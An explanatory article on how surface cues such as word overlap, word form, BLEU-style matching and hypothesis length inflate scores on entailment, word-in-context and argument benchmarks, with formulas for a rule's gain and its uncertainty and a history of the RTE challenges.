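# How word overlap, word form and sentence length inflate scores on entailment and word-sense benchmarks

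## The two tasks, and how to score a simple rule on them

A benchmark of language understanding is a fixed set of questions with recorded answers that researchers use to compare computer programs. The score is usually the percentage of questions a program answers correctly. A high score is evidence of understanding only if the questions are hard to answer without it, but a program can answer some questions in several well-known benchmarks with a surface rule. Such a rule predicts the answer from which words appear, their overlap, their form or the length of the text, without using meaning. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in a dataset but is not the skill the test is meant to measure.

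Calculating how much a surface rule adds to a score is simple but easy to get wrong. For example, a rule can be right two times out of three and add nothing to the score.

### The two tasks

In natural-language inference (NLI), also called textual entailment, a program decides whether one text, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, published about 570,000 such pairs as the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). They paid workers to write the hypotheses. In the workers' instructions, the example premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors," contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch," and is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick," which may or may not be true. Some tests merge contradiction and neutral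 into one label, "not entailment".

The task is meant to test whether a program can work out what follows from a text. That requires knowledge of word meanings (dogs are animals), sentence structure, and often everyday facts (a field is outdoors).

In the word-in-context task, a program reads two sentences that share a word and decides whether the word has the same sense in both. In one example from *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues), the sentences are "Room and board" and "He nailed boards across the windows", and the senses differ. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2018), in *WiC*, built the dataset to test whether a program's representation of a word changes with its context. Because both sentences contain the same target word, a program that represents a word identically wherever it occurs can do no better than guess. This design does not by itself rule out other shortcuts,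 such as using the lengths of the two sentences.

A lemma is the dictionary form of a word, so "board" and "boards" are different word forms with one lemma. Lexical overlap is the share of words, or of lemmas, that two texts have in common. In the example with the dogs, the entailed hypothesis shares one of its four words with the premise ("are"), the contradicted one shares two of seven, and the neutral one shares three of eight. Overlap is lowest for the entailed hypothesis, so a rule that treats high overlap as a sign of entailment would fail here. Whether it fails on most pairs has to be measured, and the answer can differ between datasets.

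### Labels, data sets and baselines

An item's label is its recorded answer, which can be uncertain because annotators sometimes disagree. Bowman and colleagues collected five judgements on each of about 57,000 of their pairs and kept the label that at least three of the five annotators chose. Individual judgements agreed with that label 89% of the time, and 2% of the pairs had no majority.

Labels in the word-in-context dataset come from lexical resources, and a pair counts as "same" if the resource lists both sentences under one sense. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados removed pairs whose senses were close together, then asked people to judge samples without a dictionary. The judges matched the label 80% of the time on the pairs that remained and 57% of the time on the pairs removed. In *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the difficulty to the task, which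 never states how fine a distinction between senses should count. When they gave six open models, all released by early 2025, a list of candidate senses along with the two sentences, average accuracy on a new dataset of the same kind rose from 67.7% to 71.9%. The useful range for a rule on this task is therefore from 50% (guessing) to roughly 80% (a person without a dictionary), and a gain of four points is more than an eighth of that range.

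Benchmark builders usually divide the labelled items into three sets. Programs learn from the training set, and developers use the validation set to adjust their methods. The builders hold back the test set and use it for the official score. SNLI has 550,152 training pairs and 10,000 each for validation and testing. The word-in-context dataset has 5,428 items for training, 638 for validation and 1,400 for testing. A leaderboard is a public ranking of test scores. The SuperGLUE leaderboard ranks programs by their average score on eight tasks, including an entailment test and the word-in-context task. Each task has equal weight, so a four-point gain on one task raises the average by half a point.

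Every score needs a comparison with the majority baseline, which is the score a program gets by giving every item the most common label. This baseline depends on the base rate, which is how often a label occurs in the set of items considered. With contradiction and neutral merged, Bowman and colleagues put the majority baseline at 66% on SNLI and 71% on SICK, an inference dataset from 2014. They also ran a program that looks only at how many word edits turn one text into the other. It scored 71.9% on SNLI, about six points above the baseline, and 65.4% on SICK, nearly six points below it. Without the baseline, 65.4% might have looked like a modest success. Trained systems can also fail to beat the baseline. Wang and colleagues report that many entrants submitted the majority label on WNLI, a pronoun task recast as inference in SuperGLUE's predecessor GLUE, because for a long time nobody had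 made substantial progress on it.

### What a rule adds to a score

Suppose a test has N items and a surface rule applies to some of them. The rule's coverage, c, is the share of items it applies to. Its rule accuracy, a, is the share of covered items it labels correctly. Items that no rule covers get a fallback prediction, which in the simplest case is the majority label.

Had there been no rule, the fallback would have answered the covered items as well, and it would have been right on some share of them. Call that share d. The rule covers cN items. It gets a × cN of them right, where the fallback would have got d × cN right. Outside the covered items nothing changes. Dividing the difference by N gives the change in the score:

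gain = (a × cN − d × cN) / N = c × (a − d)

If the fallback always gives one label, d is the base rate of that label *among the covered items*. Using its base rate in the whole test instead produces gains that do not exist.

If the rule predicts the same label as the fallback, the two are right on exactly the same items, so a equals d and the gain is zero, whether the rule is right 65% or 99% of the time.

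If 600 of 1,000 word-in-context pairs are "different" and 400 are "same", the fallback labels them all "different" and scores 60%. We can then add two rules that cover separate groups of pairs.

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs covered | 200 | 500 |
| Label predicted | "same" | "different" |
| Rule right on | 120 (60%) | 325 (65%) |
| Fallback right on the same pairs | 80 (40%) | 325 (65%) |
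| Gain | 0.2 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 4 points | 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.65) = 0 |

Rule A raises the score from 60% to 64%. Rule B covers more pairs and is right more often, but it leaves the score at 60%. Comparing its 65% accuracy with the overall base rate of 60% would wrongly suggest a gain of 2.5 points.

Rule B carries some information, because "different" is more common among its pairs than elsewhere. Using that information to raise the score requires changing the answer on the other pairs. Of the 500 pairs outside rule B, 275 are "different", so the fallback's label is still the better guess there and the score can't improve. If rule B had been right on 400 of its 500 pairs, only 200 of the others would be "different", and answering "same" on all 500 of the others would raise the score to 70%.

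The value of a rule also depends on the fallback. If the fallback is a coin toss instead of the constant answer, it is right half the time on any group of pairs. Rule A then adds 0.2 × 0.10, or 2 points, and rule B adds 0.5 × 0.15, or 7.5 points, which reverses their order. Together they raise the score from 50% to 59.5%, still below the 60% that the constant answer gets with no rules at all. A paper can therefore report a gain "over chance" for rules that score below the majority baseline.

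When developers chain several rules so that the first applicable one decides, they can no longer calculate each rule's gain separately and add the gains up. Each rule covers only the items that earlier rules left over, and d becomes the accuracy of whatever would have answered otherwise, which may be a later rule. A rule that gives the same answer as the final fallback can still raise the score if it keeps items from reaching a worse rule later in the chain.

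With two labels, a rule that contradicts the fallback is right exactly where the fallback is wrong, so d = 1 − a and the gain is c × (2a − 1). Such a rule helps whenever it is right more than half the time. With three labels, both can be wrong, so d can no longer be calculated from a. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Rule-Based Heuristics in Solving Russian SuperGLUE Tasks* (Iazykova, Bystrova and colleagues, 2021) lists the coverage and percentage correct of its rules, but with three labels one also needs d to calculate the gain.

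### How far to trust a rule's accuracy

A rule accuracy measured on a limited number of items is an estimate. The standard error says how much such an estimate would typically vary from one sample of items to another. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions of a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions and gives the formula for right-or-wrong scores. For a surface rule, the relevant number of questions is the number it covers, cN:

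standard error of a = √( a(1 − a) / (cN) )

If the number of items is large, an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured accuracy should contain the true accuracy about 95% of the time. For rule A, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 53% to 67%. If coverage is held fixed, the gain formula then gives a range of 1.3 to 6.7 points around the estimated gain of 4. The rule probably helps, but the size of the gain is uncertain because rule A's accuracy is estimated from only 200 of the test's 1,000 pairs.

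If a rule covers ten items and gets seven right, its accuracy has a standard error of 14 points and an interval from 42% to 98%. The rule could therefore be worse than chance or nearly perfect. A coin would get seven or more out of ten right about 17% of the time.

When a rule gets ten out of ten correct, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the rule could never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items and found that the usual interval is too narrow on small samples. Even at 100 items, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The alternatives they recommend include the Wilson interval, an older formula whose width does not shrink to zero when every answer is right or every answer is wrong. It gives about 40% to 89% for seven out of ten, and 72% to 100% for ten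 out of ten.

A few items can change the score a lot on a small validation set. In a test of 1,000 items, ten items can move the score by at most one percentage point. CommitmentBank, one of SuperGLUE's inference tasks, has only 57 validation items, so ten of them make up 18% of the set. A rule can show a large gain there by luck, and that gain can vanish on the test set.

The formula also assumes that the items are independent, but they often aren't. Each SNLI worker wrote three hypotheses for one caption, so a caption with odd wording can affect three items. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test. The word-in-context test set is less affected because Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados allowed no sentence to repeat and no word to appear in more than three pairs.

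Searching for rules makes matters worse. Somebody who tries a hundred useless rules on a balanced two-label test, each covering ten items, should expect about 17 of them to be right on seven or more. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, deal with this for single words. For a word that occurs n times and goes with a certain label in a share p of those cases, they calculate

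z = (p − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

where p₀ is the share to expect if the word told nothing about the label, one third in the case of SNLI. A large z means that chance is a poor explanation. Because they tested some 28,000 words, they divided the error rate they were willing to accept, 1%, by that number (a Bonferroni correction). The effect is that a rare word with a striking percentage may fail the test while a common word with a slight tilt passes it. The same caution applies to hand-written rules, though people who write them seldom record how many they tried and dropped. A fresh set of items is then the only real check.

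### A single cue in a real test: "not"

The best-known use of such measures is on a neighbouring task, the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task. A program is given a claim, a reason for it, and two candidate warrants, which are statements that could connect the reason to the claim, and has to pick the warrant that does. In one item the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

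Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, tested BERT on this task. BERT is a language model from 2018 that developers first train on a large body of text and then train further on the task at hand. Its best run reached 77%, three points below the average for people without training in the task. Niven and Kao doubted that the model could know enough about the world to do this, and they looked for cues in the warrants. They define three measures for a cue, such as a single word:

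- *Applicability* is the number of items in which the cue occurs in one warrant and not in the other.
- *Productivity* is the share of those items in which the warrant with the cue is the right one.
- *Coverage* is applicability divided by the total number of items.

Productivity is another name for rule accuracy, and coverage means the same as before. Niven and Kao count a cue as useful if its productivity exceeds one divided by the number of labels, which is equivalent to using a random guess as the fallback. With two labels, the gain from a cue in this test is therefore coverage × (productivity − 0.5).

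The strongest single word they found was "not". The last column below applies the gain formula to their figures.

| Items | Productivity | Coverage | Gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 65% | 66% | 9.9 points |
| Validation | 62% | 44% | 5.3 points |
| Test | 52% | 77% | 1.5 points |
| All | 61% | 64% | 7.0 points |

The cue is real in the training data. It covers about 800 of the 1,210 items, so the standard error of its productivity is under two points. But on the test items, picking the warrant with "not" would score only 51.5%. BERT's best run was 27 points above guessing, so "not" alone cannot explain that score. Niven and Kao point to other cues, including "is", "do", "are" and pairs such as "will not", but do not measure what all the cues would score together on the test set.

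Their stronger evidence comes from two experiments on the model. In the first, they trained and tested BERT on the warrants alone, without the claim or reason, which left no argument to understand. The best run still reached 71%. Adding the reason raised the best run to 75%, and adding the claim instead raised it to 73%. Niven and Kao add these gains of four and two points to the 71% to account for the whole 77%. That sum is not very convincing, because it combines the best of 20 runs from different set-ups and the median run got worse when they added either part, but the 71% itself is hard to dismiss.

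In the second experiment they balanced the cues by adding a copy of every item, with the claim negated and the other warrant as the right answer. If Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the warrant that all other engines redirect to it becomes correct. Each pair of warrants now occurs twice with opposite labels, so the productivity of "not", or of any other cue in the warrants, is exactly 50%. Any program that ignores the claim gets exactly one of the two versions right. BERT received the claim as input, but after training on the original data it still scored 53% at best, with a median of 50.5%. It had evidently not learned from the original items how a warrant bears on a claim.

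Niven and Kao call the new items adversarial. Benjamin Heinzerling objects in *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived*, published in The Gradient, that the word normally means items that mislead a model, whereas these only make the cues uninformative. "Balanced" is more accurate.

The result applies to BERT as Niven and Kao trained it, and later models did better. In *Shortcutted Commonsense*, Branco, Branco and colleagues (2021) reached 83% on the balanced version with RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained successor of BERT. Without the reason, the same model still reached 78.5%. They suspect that further shortcuts remain, but they searched for word cues and found none strong enough to explain the score. The score could also reflect some grasp of meaning. In the Google example, a person could guess the right warrant from the claim alone by understanding that only one warrant is favourable to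 Google.

Newer models can also attempt the task without training on it, so they don't learn cues from its training items. Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026), in *ArgBench*, gave the original test to Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, with only an instruction. It scored 0.865 on macro F1, which averages performance over the two labels and has a maximum of 1. With four worked examples, it scored 0.908. A preference for "not" would barely help on those test items, so it cannot explain these scores. Memorization might contribute, since the items have been public since 2018 and could have been in the model's training text.

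## Word overlap in the first textual entailment challenge

In 2005 Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini organised the first shared test of textual entailment for PASCAL, an EU-funded research network. The test is usually called RTE-1, for "recognising textual entailment", and its pairs are still part of SuperGLUE. PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop* (2005) contains the organisers' report and the participants' papers, so readers can compare rules that count shared words with far more elaborate systems on the same data.

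### How annotators chose the pairs

Annotators collected pairs from seven applications of language technology: information retrieval, comparable documents, reading comprehension, question answering, information extraction, machine translation and paraphrase acquisition. For question answering, they paired a passage that a search system had returned for a question with a statement made from the question and a candidate answer. For comparable documents, they compared sentences from different news articles about the same story.

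In each application, half the pairs were entailed and half were not, so the majority baseline was 50%. A second judge labelled each pair without seeing its context. The two judges agreed on about 80% of the pairs, and the organisers discarded the rest along with a further 13% that seemed controversial. That left 567 development pairs, for tuning the programs, and 800 test pairs. The labels were fairly reliable, since a participant who later judged all 800 test pairs independently agreed with 95% of them.

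The organisers knew that word overlap might give the answers away, so they asked annotators to avoid a high correlation between overlap and entailment, as well as to limit the number of difficult pairs. The resulting correlation was weak. In the test set, entailed hypotheses shared an average of 69% of their words with the premise and the others shared 64%, according to Bentivogli, Dagan and colleagues in *The Fifth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*.

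However, most pairs with very high overlap were negative, a pattern the organisers noticed only in retrospect. In one test pair, the premise is "Lyon is actually the gastronomic capital of France" and the hypothesis is that Lyon is the capital of France. Every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, but the label is "not entailed". Annotators who wanted to defeat methods that count shared words had probably looked for pairs like this one.

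Johan Bos and Katja Markert, who entered a system from Edinburgh and Leeds, found that very high word overlap pointed to non-entailment in the test set. Their overlap score gives each lemma in the hypothesis a weight, with rare words weighing more. It adds the weight if the lemma occurs in the premise and subtracts it if not, then divides by the total weight, giving a result between −1 (nothing shared) and 1 (everything shared). Training a program on the development set produced a simple rule that labels a pair "entailed" if the score exceeds 0.16. This rule labeled 55.5% of the test pairs correctly. When Bos and Markert later trained the program on the test pairs themselves, the resulting rule was "entailed" for scores between −0.20 and 0.92 and "not entailed" above 0.92.

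The reversal hurt systems that treated overlap as a measure of confidence. Glickman, Dagan and Moshe Koppel used web page counts to estimate how likely each word of the hypothesis was, given the words of the premise. The pairs on which their system was most confident of entailment tended to be negative. A group at MITRE, an American research organisation, had trained a word-alignment model on news articles and their headlines, where it predicted entailment with about 80% accuracy. The group called its scores on the RTE-1 development pairs "next to useless". It suspected that the negative pairs overlapped too much by design, and switched to a method that copies the majority label of the five most similar development pairs and does not assume that more overlap always favours entailment.

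### Simple and elaborate systems

Sixteen groups submitted results, including 25 runs that answered all 800 test pairs. These complete runs scored between 49.5% and 58.6%. The organisers calculated that a score above 53.5% was better than chance at the 0.05 level, meaning that random guessing would land that far from 50% less than one time in twenty. Nine of the 25 runs scored below that threshold.

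Rada Mihalcea, who did not take part, told the organisers that a decision tree using only word overlap scored 56.8%. Only two complete runs beat it, both with 58.6%, or about 15 more correct pairs out of 800. One came from the system based on web counts and the other from MITRE's system, which combined alignment and string similarity. Neither system analysed the grammar of the sentences.

Five systems used logical provers, which translate both texts into formulas and try to derive one from the other. The organisers observed that sophistication "did not correlate fully with performance", and Bos and Markert's results suggest why. Their prover found a proof for only 30 of the test pairs (3.75%), and 23 of those (77%) were labelled "entailed". Answering "entailed" for those 30 pairs and "not entailed" for the rest would score only two points higher than always answering "not entailed". When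 Bos and Markert added the prover and related features to their overlap rule, the score rose from 55.5% to 56.25%, a gain of six pairs. They blame a lack of background knowledge, which the prover needed to derive most of the true entailments.

Word overlap also cannot distinguish between hypotheses that contain the same words. One premise reports that Latvia defeated Turkey in a football playoff. The test set pairs this premise with two hypotheses, one that Latvia defeated Turkey and one that Turkey defeated Latvia, both in the passive. Any rule that only counts shared words gives them the same answer and so gets one wrong. Lucy Vanderwende and colleagues at Microsoft judged by hand that an ideal grammatical analysis would settle 37% of the test pairs, or 49% with a thesaurus. They expected a real parser to do worse.

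### A translation metric as an entailment rule

Diana Pérez and Enrique Alfonseca, of the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid, built their rule from BLEU, a formula for scoring machine translations. BLEU compares a candidate translation with one or more reference translations by people. Pérez and Alfonseca replaced these with the two texts of an entailment pair and proceeded as follows:

1. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, calculate the share of the candidate's sequences that also occur in the reference. A repeated sequence counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference.
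2. Average the four shares.
3. If the candidate is shorter than the reference, multiply by the ratio of their lengths.
4. Answer "entailed" if the result is above a threshold, and "not entailed" otherwise.

They tried both the hypothesis and the premise as the candidate text on the development set, each time choosing the threshold that gave the most correct answers. With the hypothesis as the candidate, the best threshold was 0.157 and the rule got 302 of 567 pairs right (53%). With the premise as the candidate, the best threshold was 0.1 and the rule got 309 right (54%), so they used the premise for the test.

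One of their own examples illustrates the rule. The premise is that the Philippine Stock Exchange Composite Index "rose 0.1 percent to 1573.65", and the hypothesis is that it "dropped". The premise has 11 words, and 6 of them occur in the hypothesis. So do 5 of its 10 two-word sequences, 4 of its 9 three-word sequences and 3 of its 8 four-word sequences. The average of these shares is 0.47, and no length penalty applies because the premise is the longer text. This is far above the threshold of 0.1, so the rule classifies the pair as entailed, even though "dropped" is the opposite of "rose".

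The choice of the premise as the candidate was doubtful, since an advantage of seven pairs out of 567 could easily be due to chance. It also makes the score measure how much of the premise the hypothesis repeats, whereas entailment depends on whether the premise supports the hypothesis. Adding an irrelevant clause to the premise lowers the score without affecting the entailment.

In *Recognizing Textual Entailment With a Modified BLEU Algorithm*, Szymanski argues for making the hypothesis the candidate and dropping the length penalty, since hypotheses are normally shorter than premises. Standard BLEU multiplies the four shares together before taking a root, so a pair with no four-word sequence in common scores zero, as 63% of the RTE-1 development pairs did. Szymanski replaced this step with an ordinary average, and the modified rule scored 53.8% on the test set, against 52.0% for standard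 BLEU. The modified rule narrowly cleared the organisers' threshold for beating chance, and standard BLEU did not. Szymanski could not reproduce the Madrid results exactly.

### 49.5% and 70% from the same rule

The organisers' results include two runs from Madrid. One answered all 800 test pairs and scored 49.5%, slightly worse than giving the same answer to every pair. The other scored 70%, the highest accuracy of any listed run, but it answered only 19% of the pairs. The rules allowed runs to skip pairs, provided that the program itself decided which ones.

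For their second run, Pérez and Alfonseca added a filter that let through only pairs from the comparable-documents subset, where the rule had done best during development. The filter selected pairs by the application name supplied with each one, not by their text or by how far the BLEU score was from the threshold. In the complete run, the rule's accuracy on the same subset was also 70%, so the second run was in effect the first run without its answers to the other six subsets.

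The table compares the BLEU rule with two stronger word-based systems. One is the system based on web counts. The other, from Jijkoun and de Rijke (2006) in *Recognizing Textual Entailment*, matches each word of the hypothesis with the most similar word of the premise. The subset sizes follow from the published percentages.

| Subset | Test pairs | BLEU rule | Web counts | Word similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
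| Comparable documents | 150 | 70.0% | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| Information extraction | 120 | 50.0% | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| Machine translation | 120 | 37.5% | 56.7% | 45.8% |
| Question answering | 130 | 42.3% | 49.2% | 46.2% |
| Reading comprehension | 140 | 45.7% | 52.9% | 52.1% |
| Paraphrase acquisition | 50 | 46.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% |
| Information retrieval | 90 | 48.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| All | 800 | 49.5% | 58.6% | 57.3% |

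The BLEU rule got 105 of the 150 comparable-documents pairs right, but only 291 of the other 650, or 45%. That is more than two standard errors below chance, so reversing its answers on those pairs would have given a higher score. If the partial run had answered "not entailed" wherever it abstained, it would have scored 53.75% on the whole test, which is a fairer figure than its 70% to compare with the scores of the complete runs.

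Bentivogli and colleagues nevertheless cite the 70% as the best accuracy in RTE-1 in 2005, and write that the best accuracy rose to 75.4% in RTE-2. The rise was almost 17 points when measured from the best complete run in RTE-1, though the two rounds used different pairs.

### Why one subset was easy

The best system reached 87% on comparable documents. The organisers' tentative explanation is that when two articles report the same event, sentences that seem to match usually do mean the same thing. Annotators also found these pairs by looking for similar sentences in existing articles. In most other subsets they wrote or adapted the hypothesis, which gave them more opportunity to build a false statement from the premise's words.

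Small differences in wording were also more informative here. In one pair, a bronze bust of the actor Spencer Tracy sold for $174,000 in the premise and $180,447 in the hypothesis. Jijkoun and de Rijke's system gives rare words more weight, and exact sums of money are rare, so the mismatch lowered the score to 0.44. A true pair about voters' apathy in a European election scored 0.88.

Their system beat chance only because of this subset. Plain word overlap, without weights or similarity, scored even higher on it (86%). When Jijkoun and de Rijke removed the subset from both the development and the test data, their full system's accuracy fell from 57.3% to 51.2%, no better than guessing. Comparable documents make up less than a fifth of the test pairs, but a 33-point lead on them raises total accuracy by about six points. Without these pairs, the system based on web counts would have scored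 52.9%, which is not clearly better than chance either.

The overall accuracy of plain overlap also varied with the split between development and test data. When Jijkoun and de Rijke randomly divided all 1,367 pairs into new development and test sets ten times, it ranged from 52.5% to 56.5%. Mihalcea's 56.8% is just above that range, so part of its lead over most entrants may have been luck.

### Overlap in the later rounds

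For the second round, the organisers tried to provide more realistic pairs, mostly from the output of actual systems (Bar-Haim, Dagan and colleagues, *The second pascal recognising textual entailment challenge*). This seems to have made word overlap more useful. Szymanski's modified BLEU rule, with its threshold unchanged, scored 60.4% on the RTE-2 development set.

Bentivogli and colleagues followed one overlap baseline, from a set of eight that Yashar Mehdad and Bernardo Magnini proposed in 2009, through the first five rounds. It ignores very common words such as "the" and counts how many of the remaining words the two texts share, without adjusting for length. The table shows its accuracy and the average overlap in each test set, given as a share of the words in the hypothesis rather than as a raw count. The best RTE-1 score is that of the best complete run.

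| Round | Overlap, entailed | Overlap, not entailed | Baseline | Median group | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE-1 (2005) | 69% | 64% | 55.4% | 56.2% | 58.6% |
| RTE-2 (2006) | 71% | 63% | 54.4% | 59.0% | 75.4% |
| RTE-3 (2007) | 70% | 56% | 62.4% | 61.8% | 80.0% |
| RTE-4 (2008) | 69% | 57% unknown, 68% contradiction | 56.6% | 58.3% | 74.6% |
| RTE-5 (2009) | 77% | 62% unknown, 79% contradiction | 57.5% | 61.5% | 73.5% |

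In RTE-3 the baseline beat the median group. Entailed and other pairs differed most in word overlap in that round, and systems also scored highest, which led Bentivogli and colleagues to suggest that RTE-3 was the easiest of the five rounds. Better methods alone therefore cannot explain the record score of 80%. But the best system scored almost 18 points above the baseline, so it must have used much more than the baseline's count of shared words.

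Results still varied with the source of the pairs. Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues (2007), in *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, report an average accuracy of 71% on pairs from question answering and 52% on pairs from information extraction. They call the distribution of examples arbitrary "to a large extent", because annotators selected them by hand. An overlap rule's score on such a test therefore depends partly on which pairs the annotators chose.

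From RTE-4 on, the organisers divided the negative pairs into those where the hypothesis contradicts the premise and those where the premise doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true. Contradictory hypotheses overlap with the premise about as much as entailed ones do, since denying a statement usually takes the same words as making it. Overlap can therefore help to recognise hypotheses that go beyond the premise, but it is almost no help in recognising contradictions.

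RTE-5 also included a trial on less hand-picked data, in which systems had to search sets of ten news articles for every sentence that entailed a given hypothesis. Only 800 of the 17,280 sentence-hypothesis pairs, or about 5%, were positive. As a baseline, the organisers ran an ordinary search engine, which ranks sentences by the words they share with the query, and accepted its top ten results for each hypothesis. Of the sentences it returned, 47% entailed the hypothesis, and it found 47.5% of all the entailing sentences. On the official measure, which combines these two figures, it scored 47.2, while the best of the eight participating teams scored 45.6. Ten was the best of the four cut-offs the organisers tried, but accepting fifteen results also narrowly beat every team. Most sentences in a news article have nothing to do with a given hypothesis, so matching words removes most of the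 wrong answers. Annotators who pick challenging negatives by hand leave out those easy cases.

### The RTE task in GLUE and SuperGLUE

The RTE task in GLUE merges the pairs from RTE-1, RTE-2, RTE-3 and RTE-5 and treats contradiction and unknown as one label. SuperGLUE reuses the same data. The overlap baseline in the table averages 57.4% across the 3,000 pairs in the test sets of those four rounds, weighted by test set size. Wang and colleagues report that models scored about 56% on the task when GLUE launched in 2018, so early neural systems did no better than a count of shared words.

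Scores then rose quickly. When SuperGLUE appeared in 2019, Wang and colleagues reported 86.3% for the best models and 93.6% for people. In 2022 the model Vega v2 reached 96.0% on the SuperGLUE leaderboard. Models released in 2025 and 2026 can therefore improve on that score by at most four points. Some of the remaining errors may come from disputed labels, since a careful reader disagreed with 5% of the labels in the RTE-1 test set. Shared words alone cannot explain such scores, because the overlap baseline gets more than 40% of the same pairs wrong.

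## Clues in the hypothesis alone: word choice and length in SNLI and MultiNLI

An overlap rule needs both the premise and the hypothesis, but in the large datasets that followed the RTE challenges, a classifier can often predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Researchers test for this with a hypothesis-only baseline, a classifier trained and scored without the premises, much as Niven and Kao trained BERT on warrants without the arguments. If the hypothesis-only classifier beats the majority baseline, the hypotheses contain clues to their labels.

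### How workers wrote the hypotheses

About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote the SNLI hypotheses. Bowman and colleagues showed them the caption of a photo, but not the photo, and asked for three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. Each original caption, used as the premise, therefore has one hypothesis per label, so always guessing the most common label gives an accuracy close to a third.

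Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, used almost the same procedure for MultiNLI, a set of 433,000 pairs. They took the premises from ten genres of English, including fiction, government reports, travel guides and telephone conversations. The training data and the "matched" test set come from five of these genres, and the "mismatched" test set comes from the other five.

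MultiNLI's 387 workers wrote an average of more than 1,100 hypotheses each, against about 230 each in SNLI. People who write that many sentences are likely to settle on quick methods. For a false caption, a worker can write that the people in the photo are asleep, which contradicts almost any activity. The same sentence fits many premises, nearly always with the same label. Bowman and colleagues told workers not to reuse a sentence for different captions, but a worker could still reuse an idea.

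*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an SNLI example in which the hypothesis for each label changes the premise in a different way. In the premise, a woman selling bamboo sticks talks to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis describes them more vaguely, as "at least three people". The neutral hypothesis adds that she sells the sticks to help provide for her family. The contradiction uses "not" to deny that she is taking money for her sticks.

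### Scores without the premise

Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier, on the hypotheses and their labels. The classifier treats a text as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences.

| Test set | Majority baseline | Hypothesis only | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 32.7 points |
| MultiNLI, matched | 35.4% | 53.9% | 18.5 points |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 35.2% | 52.3% | 17.1 points |

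The classifier did almost as well on the mismatched genres as on the matched ones. This suggests that the clues in MultiNLI come mostly from how people write hypotheses and depend little on the topic.

Stronger classifiers score somewhat higher from the hypothesis alone. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) reached 70.1% on SNLI with BERT. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) reached 61.7% on MultiNLI with a version of T5, a language model from Google.

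### Words that go with a label

To find the clues, Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(word, label) = log( p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) )

The ratio compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. PMI is zero when the two are unrelated and positive when they occur together more often than that.

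A rare word can get a high PMI by chance, so Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to each count. A word that occurs five times, always in contradictions, then has counts of 105, 100 and 100 for the three labels and is only weakly associated with contradiction. The word "sleeping" remains strongly associated with it. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) counted "sleeping" 1,747 times in a sample of 133,629 SNLI training pairs, 84% of the time in a contradiction. Adding 100 to each count lowers that share only to 77%.

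| Label | Typical words in SNLI | Typical words in MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | outdoors, instrument, animal, least | some, something, sometimes, various |
| Neutral | tall, sad, first, favorite | because, popular, many, most |
| Contradiction | nobody, no, sleeping, cat | no, never, nothing |

A worker can make a hypothesis true by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". To make it neutral, the worker can add a detail that the premise neither confirms nor rules out, such as a person's height or a reason for what they are doing. "Cat" is probably associated with contradiction because many of the photos show dogs. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since their example of an entailed caption contains "animals" and "outdoors".

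No single word accounts for much of the classifier's score. "Sleeping" appears in 1.3% of the hypotheses in Proebsting and Poliak's sample. Always answering "entailment" or always answering "neutral" would be right on at most 16% of these pairs, so answering "contradiction" instead gains about one point. For "nobody", "contradiction" is right more often (93%), but the word appears in only 0.4% of the hypotheses and adds about 0.4 points. When Proebsting and Poliak limited a simple word-based classifier to the ten most informative words, it barely beat the majority baseline on SNLI. The 67% that fastText reached must therefore come from many weak clues combined.

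### Length

In SNLI, neutral hypotheses have a median length of nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer. This fits the habits above, since adding a detail lengthens a sentence and leaving one out shortens it. According to Gururangan and colleagues, about half of the hypotheses with five tokens or fewer are entailed, and about half of those with twelve or more are neutral. A rule based on these two cut-offs would be right about half the time on the pairs it covers, compared with a third for random guessing. Length is a much less reliable clue than the word "sleeping", but it applies to far more pairs.

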